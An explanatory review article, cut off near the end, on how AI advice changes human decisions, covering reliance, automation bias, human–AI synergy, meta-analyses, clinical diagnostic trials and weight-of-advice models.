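# How human decisions change when an AI gives advice, and what human factors research has yet to explain

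## Deciding alone and deciding with an AI advisor

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system offers a score, a recommendation, an answer or an argument, and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, judges use scores that estimate an arrestee's risk of reoffending, and a great many people use chatbots. The AI system is the AI advisor, and the unaided decision is the one the same person would have made on the same case without it. Research in this area tries to find out how decisions made with an AI advisor differ from unaided ones.

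Much of that research comes out of human factors, or ergonomics. The International Ergonomics Association's *Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2021) defines it as the scientific discipline that studies how people interact with the other elements of a system, and its practitioners use what they learn to design the system. Its researchers worked on cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed, and one of their older lessons also applies to AI advice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot with an autopilot has a different job, which includes watching the autopilot. Someone with an AI advisor likewise has more to do than weigh one extra piece of evidence.

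### The steps of a decision

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, split a decision into three phases: intelligence (recognising the problem and collecting information), design (working out criteria and alternatives) and choice. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making*, use Simon's scheme to show that people can use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in any phase. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, works from a finer division, a list of ten issues that runs from whether a decision is needed to how to carry it out. Six steps are convenient for following the effects of advice: a person notices a problem, gathers evidence, judges what it means, decides whether they know enough to act, chooses, and learns from the result. People skip steps and go back, so the order is only a rough guide.

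*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. In one of its cases, a 20-year-old student is at the cinema with friends on a Friday night when he suddenly gets a very severe headache. He can look after himself at home, see a doctor urgently or less urgently, or call an ambulance. If he decides alone, he notices that this pain is unlike earlier ones, perhaps asks a friend, concludes that it is a migraine or something worse, and acts, whether or not he feels sure enough. Within a day or so he has some idea whether he was right.

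Now he opens a chatbot. He noticed the pain himself, but the reply can change the question he is trying to answer, from how to dull the pain to whether this is an emergency. The evidence changes too, because the chatbot has only what he types. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their participants' conversations, and in 16 the first message contained only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the participant supplied more symptoms later. Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they could get.

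Miller points out that anyone with a decision aid has to judge the aid (is its reasoning sound?) as well as the world (what is causing this headache?). The student has little information for judging the aid. Two participants in the experiment sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice, to seek emergency care.

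Then he has to decide whether he knows enough to stop looking, and a quick, fluent reply may lead him to stop early. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, 65% of those who had consulted AI for health information named quick or immediate information or support as a major reason, and 41% wanted to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The reply can also change the options he chooses from, for better or worse. In one conversation that Bean and colleagues read, the model's suggestions included an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

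Learning from the result is harder than it sounds. Eigner and Händler describe AI-assisted decisions as a repeating cycle that ends in feedback, from which the person learns when to trust the advisor. If the student stays home and feels fine on Saturday, he learns that the headache passed. He doesn't learn whether staying home was good advice. (The models in this experiment date from 2024 and today's are much stronger, so the error counts are old. The student still has to describe his symptoms and decide what to make of the reply.)

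### Kinds of AI advisor

AI advisors differ in which of these steps they affect most. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work that automation can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The common kinds of advisor help at different stages of this work.

A risk score condenses a case into a number. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of one example, the Public Safety Assessment, at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses nine factors about an arrestee's criminal history, together with age, to produce three risk scores: for failing to appear in court, for a new crime and for a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with other information to recommend that the judge either set cash bail or release the arrestee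 without a deposit.

Software that marks a spot on an X-ray directs the doctor's attention, and the doctor has to work out what the spot is. A chatbot works in words, so it can give evidence, alternatives and arguments as well as an answer. An agent also carries out steps itself, such as searching records or running code, and the person may be involved only to approve a plan or a finished result. By then the agent has done much of the work of noticing and gathering information, and the person sees only what it found.

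The timing of advice also varies. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) distinguishes advice shown with the problem, only after the person has given a first answer, on request, or after a delay. Asking for a first answer gives researchers a record of something close to the unaided decision. The measure is imperfect, because having to answer first may itself make people think harder.

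### Reliance and its errors

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, whatever one says or feels about it. Trust is an attitude, and a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both concepts to automation researchers in the 1990s, who called them misuse and disuse.

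When a person and an AI give the same answer, their agreement does not show that the person relied on the advice, because the person might have given that answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is correct. Overreliance means giving up a correct first answer after wrong advice, and underreliance means keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice.

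Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. It is one cause of overreliance, but a person can also follow wrong advice after weighing it fairly, because the AI is usually right and nothing in the case revealed the error. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka describes two kinds of error that the bias may produce. In a commission error, the person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software didn't mark. Omission errors don't quite count as "following advice", because the aid gave none and the person took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

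A person's decision also depends on what they know about the AI and about the case. A mental model is a person's working idea of what the AI does, what it is good at and when it fails. Situation awareness is about the case at hand. The engineer Mica Endsley defines it as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses her definition. A mental model is fairly stable, while situation awareness needs constant updating. The student at the cinema could have a good mental model of the chatbot, knowing that it goes wrong when a description lacks detail, but poor situation awareness, because he hasn't noticed that his neck is stiff.

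### Why two separate scores do not give the joint one

Studies of AI advice compare up to three conditions, which Ben-Michael and colleagues name human-alone, AI-alone and human-with-AI. Human augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than alone, while human–AI synergy, which much of the literature calls complementarity, means that the two together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, reports the two comparisons separately, and their results differ a good deal. Augmentation is easy to get when the AI is much better than the person, because the person need only copy it. Steyvers and Kumar ask why a person should be involved at all in that case, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

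The scores for human alone and AI alone do not predict the score for human with AI, as a small example shows. Suppose a person and an AI separately answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer. Both are right in 70 cases, only the AI in 15, only the human in 10, and neither in 5, so the human alone scores 80 and the AI alone 85.

Now suppose the person answers the same questions while seeing the AI's answers. Each question has only two possible answers, so the two agree whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree in 75 cases and disagree in 25. If the person keeps every shared answer, 70 of those are right and 5 are wrong, and the final score depends on the 25 disagreements. Resolving them all correctly gives a score of 95, while resolving them all wrongly gives 70, which is lower than either the person or the AI scores alone.

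More generally, let *a* be the share of the 15 cases where only the AI is right in which the person takes the AI's answer. Let *h* be the share of the 10 cases where only the human is right in which the person holds firm. Then:

joint score = 70 + 15*a* + 10*h*

Always following the AI gives 85, and never following it gives 80. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and switches in a fixed share *p* of all disagreements, has *a* = *p* and *h* = 1 − *p*. That gives 80 + 5*p* on average, which is always between 80 and 85. So changing how much the person relies on the AI across the board cannot produce synergy here. The person has to switch sufficiently more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Someone who accepts the AI's answer in 12 of the 15 disagreements where it is right must still keep their own answer in at least 4 of the 10 where it is wrong to beat the AI alone.

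The range of possible results depends on how far the human's and the AI's errors overlap, as well as on their separate scores. In every row below, the human alone scores 80 and the AI alone scores 85.

| Both right | Only AI right | Only human right | Neither right | Lowest joint score | Highest joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 70 | 95 |
| 80 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 80 | 85 |
| 65 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 65 | 100 |

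If the human is never right when the AI is wrong, the pair cannot outperform the AI, however well the human handles disagreements. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish this kind of failure from the kind where the person could have improved on the AI's answer but didn't. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions that the correlation between human and AI errors must meet for a joint gain to be possible, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks.

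Real data can closely resemble the invented example. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%. Always choosing the better of the two answers would therefore give 78.0% accuracy, and always choosing the worse would give 49.8%. The humans' errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60), so on these questions a person was a more useful partner for the AI than a second AI.

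Disagreement is also common in practice. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it and about 25% of cases where the judge had. In some of these cases, nobody can tell whether the decision or the recommendation was right, because the judge imposed bail and no one could observe what the arrestee would have done if released without it.

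The arithmetic also assumes that the person first reaches the same answer they would have given alone, and that they never change it when the AI agrees. If the advice arrives together with the problem, the person may never form that first answer. And if the AI agrees with a correct answer but argues for it badly, the person could abandon it. In either case the joint score can fall outside the range in the table, and only a test with people can show whether it does.

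The DECIDE-AI Steering Group (2021), a group of clinicians and researchers, made this case for medicine early on in the letter *DECIDE-AI*. It argued that no one can assume users' decisions will mirror an algorithm's recommendations, especially when the users remain accountable. Developers therefore need to measure how well clinicians perform with the algorithm, in the setting where they will use it, as well as how well the algorithm performs by itself. The group, which published a reporting guideline in 2022, wanted a small early clinical stage between laboratory validation and large trials, comparable to the first phases of testing a drug. An algorithm that looks safe on stored data has not yet influenced anyone's decision, and the group wrote that going straight from there to a large trial would expose many patients to an unknown risk of harm.

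## Whether people decide better with AI

Researchers have run several hundred experiments on this question. On average, people do better with an AI than without one, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

Both findings come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many experiments. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These describe 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which yielded 370 effect sizes to pool.

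### Putting the experiments on one scale

One experiment counts correct answers, another times people, and a third has judges rate a summary. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (average with AI − average of the baseline) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their averages, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If people alone average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with the AI average 76%, *g* is about 0.6. For measures where lower is better, such as time or errors, the authors flipped the sign, so a positive *g* always means that the combination did better than the baseline.

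By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels don't show whether an effect matters in practice. A gain of 6 points would give a *g* of 1.2 in a group whose scores hardly vary and 0.3 in one whose scores vary widely.

Augmentation compares the human-AI team with the human alone, and synergy compares it with the better of the human alone or the AI alone. The table shows the averages, with 95% confidence intervals for synergy.

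| Effect sizes included | Number | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

An augmentation of 0.64 is a substantial gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one.

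In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The result for creation tasks is positive and significantly different from the result for decision tasks, but there were so few creation tasks that it is not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally between the person and the AI, since a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, both the person and the AI worked out a complete answer, and then the person picked one.

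### When the human is better, and when the AI is

The last two rows of the table show the largest contrast. The paper hypothesizes that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to defer to it. It illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

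This fits the earlier calculation that switching blindly between the two answers gives a score between the human's and the AI's. For the hotel reviews, blindly siding with the AI in 78% of disagreements would produce the observed 69%, so participants could have reached that score without knowing which advice to trust. For the birds, blind switching would give at most 81%, so people who reached 90% must have been able to tell good advice from bad at least some of the time.

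That doesn't prove that general skill at the task helped them, because the tasks differ in other ways too. For example, a wrong label on a photograph of a bird may be easy to spot, while a fake review is written to look real.

The choice of baseline also explains part of the contrast. When the human is better alone, the synergy baseline is the human, so synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. (A separate analysis of those 121 effect sizes gave 0.39 for both. The table's 0.46 and 0.40 differ because they come from models that also included the other experiments.) When the AI is better alone, the person working with it has to beat the AI alone to achieve synergy. People in those experiments gained more from the AI, 0.74 against 0.40, but still fell short of it. AI advice therefore helps less when the human is the better judge, but synergy is higher there because any improvement counts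 towards it.

### How far to trust the averages

Results vary between experiments far more than chance would explain. The usual measure, *I*², is the percentage of the variation between effect sizes that does not come from sampling error. It was 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes were positive for synergy. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. The features examined explain only some of the variation. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference on average, though a re-analysis by Berger and colleagues qualifies the result for explanations.

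Publication bias may also be a problem. The paper's tests showed signs of it for augmentation, where small studies tended to report larger gains, but not for synergy.

The AI in these studies was also old. Over a quarter of the effect sizes came from "shallow" models, which are simple statistical predictors unlike a modern chatbot. These had the worst synergy score, −0.59, while deep learning models scored −0.02. Studies from 2020 and 2021 showed clear losses (−0.56 and −0.47), but those from 2022 and the first half of 2023 showed none on average (0.01 and 0.11). A reader in 2024 could reasonably have guessed that the losses would disappear as AI improved.

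Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier meta-analysis for generative AI. As of October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier sample. People with AI did better than people alone (augmentation was 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (synergy was −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Without the experiments that had outlying results, synergy was −0.20, still a significant loss. Better AI does not automatically produce synergy, partly because it raises the baseline that people and AI together have to beat, as well as improving the advice.

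The synergy figure is based on little data, since only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. Researchers who test the AI alone may also study different things from those who don't. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which leaves out much of the work on the newest models.

The researchers also used AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from another 30 papers. These checks are small, and different models can make the same mistakes. But the new averages are close to those from data that people extracted by hand two years earlier, so the pattern probably isn't an artefact of the method.

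In the 2026 data, designs that gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance were associated with higher augmentation and higher synergy. The authors treat this as a lead to test, because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The 2024 data had fewer such designs, with only three experiments. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI judged whether it or a person was more likely to classify each image correctly, then kept its own share and passed on the rest. Together they classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

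### Trials with doctors

Medicine has produced some of the most careful individual trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half also had GPT-4. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the likeliest and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

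The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they prompted it badly, but the trial did not test that or any other explanation.

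Later trials have had more favourable results for clinicians working with AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked on the same sort of cases with a customised GPT-4 instructed to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reported a trial of GPT-4o that its researchers ran with 58 doctors in the country. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians, mostly in France, worked on complex kidney cases, and about half of the clinicians saw suggestions from GPT-5.

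| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| LUMS | 43% | 71% | above 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The rows are not comparable with one another, because the kidney trial counted how often the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three, while the others scored reasoning. Within every row, though, the order is the same, with the AI alone in front. In Everett and colleagues' trial its lead was small enough to be chance. (Their abstract puts the AI alone at 90%, and their results section at 87%.)

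Differences in design may explain why these three trials found gains when Goh and colleagues did not. Everett and colleagues changed how the doctor and the AI worked together, which may well have helped. The kidney trial gave its control group no other resources to consult, so the AI was compared with a weaker alternative. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its errors. This may have contributed to the gain, but the control group had the same training, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the AI. The type of task may matter too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized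 Surgical Care*.

The kidney trial also recorded what the clinicians thought before they saw the AI's suggestion, which shows where the shortfall came from. In 178 responses the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The clinician switched to a correct answer in 85 of these, a little under half. Damage in the other direction was rare: of 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. On these cases underreliance cost far more than overreliance. (The clinicians who were about to see the AI's suggestion got only 25.4% right at first, well below the 37.2% of the control group. Perhaps they tried less hard because help was coming, or perhaps it was chance. Either way, comparing their answers before and after would exaggerate the benefit.)

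This body of evidence is still small. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found just ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with anything from a large harm to a very large benefit.

Synergy in diagnosis seems possible. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than humans or AI systems alone, because the two make different errors. But the researchers pooled the diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe the AI.

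### A trial in routine screening

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. A Swedish trial tested AI support in real care by randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, software sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

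Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. With AI support, screening therefore found more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists had less reading to do. This is an example of augmentation in real patients, measured against a demanding baseline of two specialists.

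The trial mainly counted interval cancers, those found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Together with the sensitivities, these rates imply that screening caught about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, a difference of about 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers caught would apparently not have surfaced as interval cancers. Catching them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm. Finding out will require longer follow-up.

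The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show synergy. It also tested a whole way of working, so the benefit may come from the marks on the scans, from the sorting, or from radiologists having more time for the difficult cases.

### Which baseline is fair

Synergy is the right standard if an AI could make the decision alone. A website that wants to remove fake reviews has no reason to pay people to judge them with the AI's advice if the AI alone is 73% accurate and people using it are 69% accurate.

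Where the AI cannot be left to decide alone, the right standard is augmentation, meaning whether a person decides better with the AI's advice than without it. The law may reserve a decision for a judge or a doctor, people may think it wrong for a machine to make it, or the AI may not reflect the values that the decision calls for. The comparison with the AI alone is still worth making in these cases, because a society can choose to accept lower accuracy in order to have a person decide, but it should know how much lower. On the kidney cases, having a clinician decide lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

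The loss in accuracy may be smaller in practice than in tests. GPT-4 scored its 92% on summaries in which doctors had already picked out the relevant findings. It did not have to interview a patient or notice what was missing, and Goh and colleagues warn against taking their result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor. LUMS reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases in the Pakistani trial, and that these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed.

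Synergy is also a harsh standard in one respect, because it compares the combination with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, and that is known only after the results are in. A hospital choosing between a doctor with AI and the AI alone may not know which will do better. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the combination scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone on average, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so using the AI alone in every experiment would not have improved results overall. With today's models it might, since they outperform humans working alone much more often.

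Finally, average scores may miss the reason for involving a person. A referee of an early version of the 2024 paper objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, serious errors. An AI could beat the doctor on average and still make a few mistakes that any doctor would catch. Vaccaro and colleagues took up the point in the published version, proposing scores that give more weight to more serious errors. Rare errors are hard to study, however, because a mistake that happens once in a thousand cases would probably not occur in the 244 cases that the doctors in Goh and colleagues' study completed.

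## How people weigh AI advice against their own judgement

In the kidney trial, clinicians who began with a wrong diagnosis switched to a correct one in fewer than half of the cases where the AI was right. Psychologists have measured a similar tendency in how people respond to advice from other people, which they also give too little weight.

### The judge–advisor experiment

In the standard experiment, a participant (the "judge") estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. The weight of advice is how far the judge moves towards the advisor, as a share of the distance between them:

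weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 200 km, sees advice of 300 km and settles on 240 km has moved 40 km of the 100 km towards the advice, which means they gave it a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully.

Across 129 datasets from such experiments, with 17,296 participants, people moved on average 39% of the way from their first estimate towards the advice (a weight of 0.39). How far they moved depended mostly on what they were told about the advisor. They moved 32% of the way when the advisor was described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the advisor was described as high in quality. Participants' age, gender and cultural individualism made no detectable difference. When participants knew nothing special about the advisor, they moved 35%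 of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasting a share price.

Psychologists call the tendency to give advice too little weight relative to one's own judgement egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's. If that is right, people should give more weight to advice from a chatbot that explains its reasons than to a number alone.

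The measure cannot show how agreement affects people, because its formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as a weight of 0, which raises the average slightly.

### How much weight the AI deserves

The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5, which is right when the person and the advisor are equally accurate. For other cases there is a formula. Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. Let *h* be the typical size of the person's error (its standard deviation), *a* the typical size of the AI's, and *r* the correlation between the two errors. If the final answer puts weight *w* on the AI and 1 − *w* on the person, its average squared error is

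*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rha*

This is smallest when

*w* = (*h*² − *rha*) ÷ (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*)

If *h* = 10 and *a* = 8, the AI is somewhat more accurate than the person. When their errors are independent (*r* = 0), the ideal weight is 100 ÷ 164, or 0.61, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 6.2, well below what either achieves alone. When *r* = 0.6, the ideal weight rises to 52 ÷ 68, or 0.76, and the error is 7.8, only slightly below the AI's 8. At *r* = 0.8, the ideal weight is exactly 1 because the person's estimate adds nothing.

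| Weight on the AI | Error if *r* = 0 | Error if *r* = 0.6 | Error if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.39 (the average in experiments) | 6.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.61 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.76 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every mixture in the table's first column does better than either the person or the AI alone. Combining numerical estimates can produce this synergy without any skill at spotting the AI's mistakes, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, so in the earlier questions, someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad always ended up between their own score and the AI's.

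The gain in accuracy depends on each person averaging their own estimate with the advice. A mean weight of 0.4 on advice could describe ten people who each move 40% of the way towards it, or four who adopt it outright and six who ignore it. If errors are independent, the typical error would be 6.8 for the ten who compromise and about 9.3 for the mixed group, where no one's errors cancel. Studies that report only the mean weight can't distinguish these groups.

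The second column resembles the overall pattern in the meta-analyses. Someone who gives the AI the average weight of 0.39 does better than they would alone (8.4 against 10) but worse than the AI (8). Underweighting good advice from an AI whose errors resemble the person's own would be enough to produce augmentation without synergy. But most of the experiments in those meta-analyses involved choices rather than estimates, so this is at best part of the explanation.

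### When the person and the AI rely on the same evidence

Few people using a chatbot have any idea how strongly their own errors correlate with the AI's (*r*). Suppose someone knows how accurate they are and how accurate the AI is, but assumes that their errors are independent when in fact *r* = 0.6. They give the AI's answer a weight of 0.61 and expect a typical error of 6.2, but the actual typical error is 7.9.

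Most of that gap comes from overconfidence. The best possible weight would have given 7.8, so using the wrong weight made a difference of only about 0.1. The larger problem is that this person believes the answer is much more precise than it is, and may act on it when they should keep looking.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independence can matter. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way and flags exactly the patients that the doctor flags, its agreement adds nothing and the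 chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion could start a treatment that the evidence doesn't justify.

Their paper turns this into a general model. There are many small clues about the right answer, and the person and the AI have each seen some of them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person with correlation neglect weights each source correctly for its accuracy but counts the shared clues twice. Advice helps if the new clues reduce the person's error more than the double counting increases it. The table shows which option has the smallest error as the AI improves.

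| Overlap | Weak AI | Middling AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | Person with AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
| Between half and an upper limit | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
| Above the upper limit | Person alone | Person or AI alone, whichever is more accurate | AI alone |

The upper limit depends on how much everyone knows before seeing any clues. If this background knowledge is as precise as the person's own information, the limit is three quarters.

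In the example with *r* = 0.6, the overlap is *ra* ÷ *h*, or 0.48. With no background knowledge, the person with the AI narrowly does best, with a typical error of 7.9 against 8 for the AI alone. If the AI's typical error fell below about 7.7 and the overlap stayed the same, the AI alone would do better.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, the AI alone will eventually outperform a person using its advice, whatever the overlap. This depends on people not changing how they use the advice. In the same model, someone who allows for the overlap correctly never does worse for having seen the advice, and always does at least as well as the AI alone. Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant from one AI generation to the next, as long as the AI draws on the same information. A new sensor, or access to records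 it could not read before, would change that. They suggest training AI advisors to predict what people miss, which would lower the overlap.

The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are, which is generous. It also predicts only modest harm from weak AI. The formula implies that correlation neglect can raise a person's average squared error by at most 12.5%, which is about 6% in the typical size of an error. If an advisor makes people much less accurate than they were alone, there must be another cause, such as overreliance.

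### What only the person knows

The ideal weight also changes from case to case. Suppose a bakery's software forecasts sales of 200 loaves on Saturday. The baker knows about a street festival that should add 80, but the software has no data on it. The baker would have guessed 180 for an ordinary Saturday, so the baker's own forecast is 260.

Averaging the two forecasts gives 230, which discards half of what the baker knows about the festival. If the software is better at predicting ordinary Saturdays, a more sensible answer is the software's 200 plus the 80 the baker expects the festival to add, which makes 280. That is further from the software's forecast than the baker's first answer of 260, so the weight of advice is −0.33. Many researchers would record this as 0, as if the baker had ignored the advice, even though the baker used the software's whole forecast and added the festival's effect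 to it.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to give its prediction much the same weight either way. The authors call this naïve advice-weighting. Participants followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Teaching people to start from the algorithm's number and adjust it only for their private information reduced errors by about a third.

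This is a different mistake from correlation neglect, but the remedy is similar. In both cases, people need to know what information the AI has used so that they can discount the clues they have in common with it and add the ones it lacks.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The findings described so far do not depend on the advisor being a machine. Researchers have disagreed for a decade about whether people treat machines differently from human advisors, and two well-known papers support opposite answers.

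In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, sometimes their own. Those who had watched the model make its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

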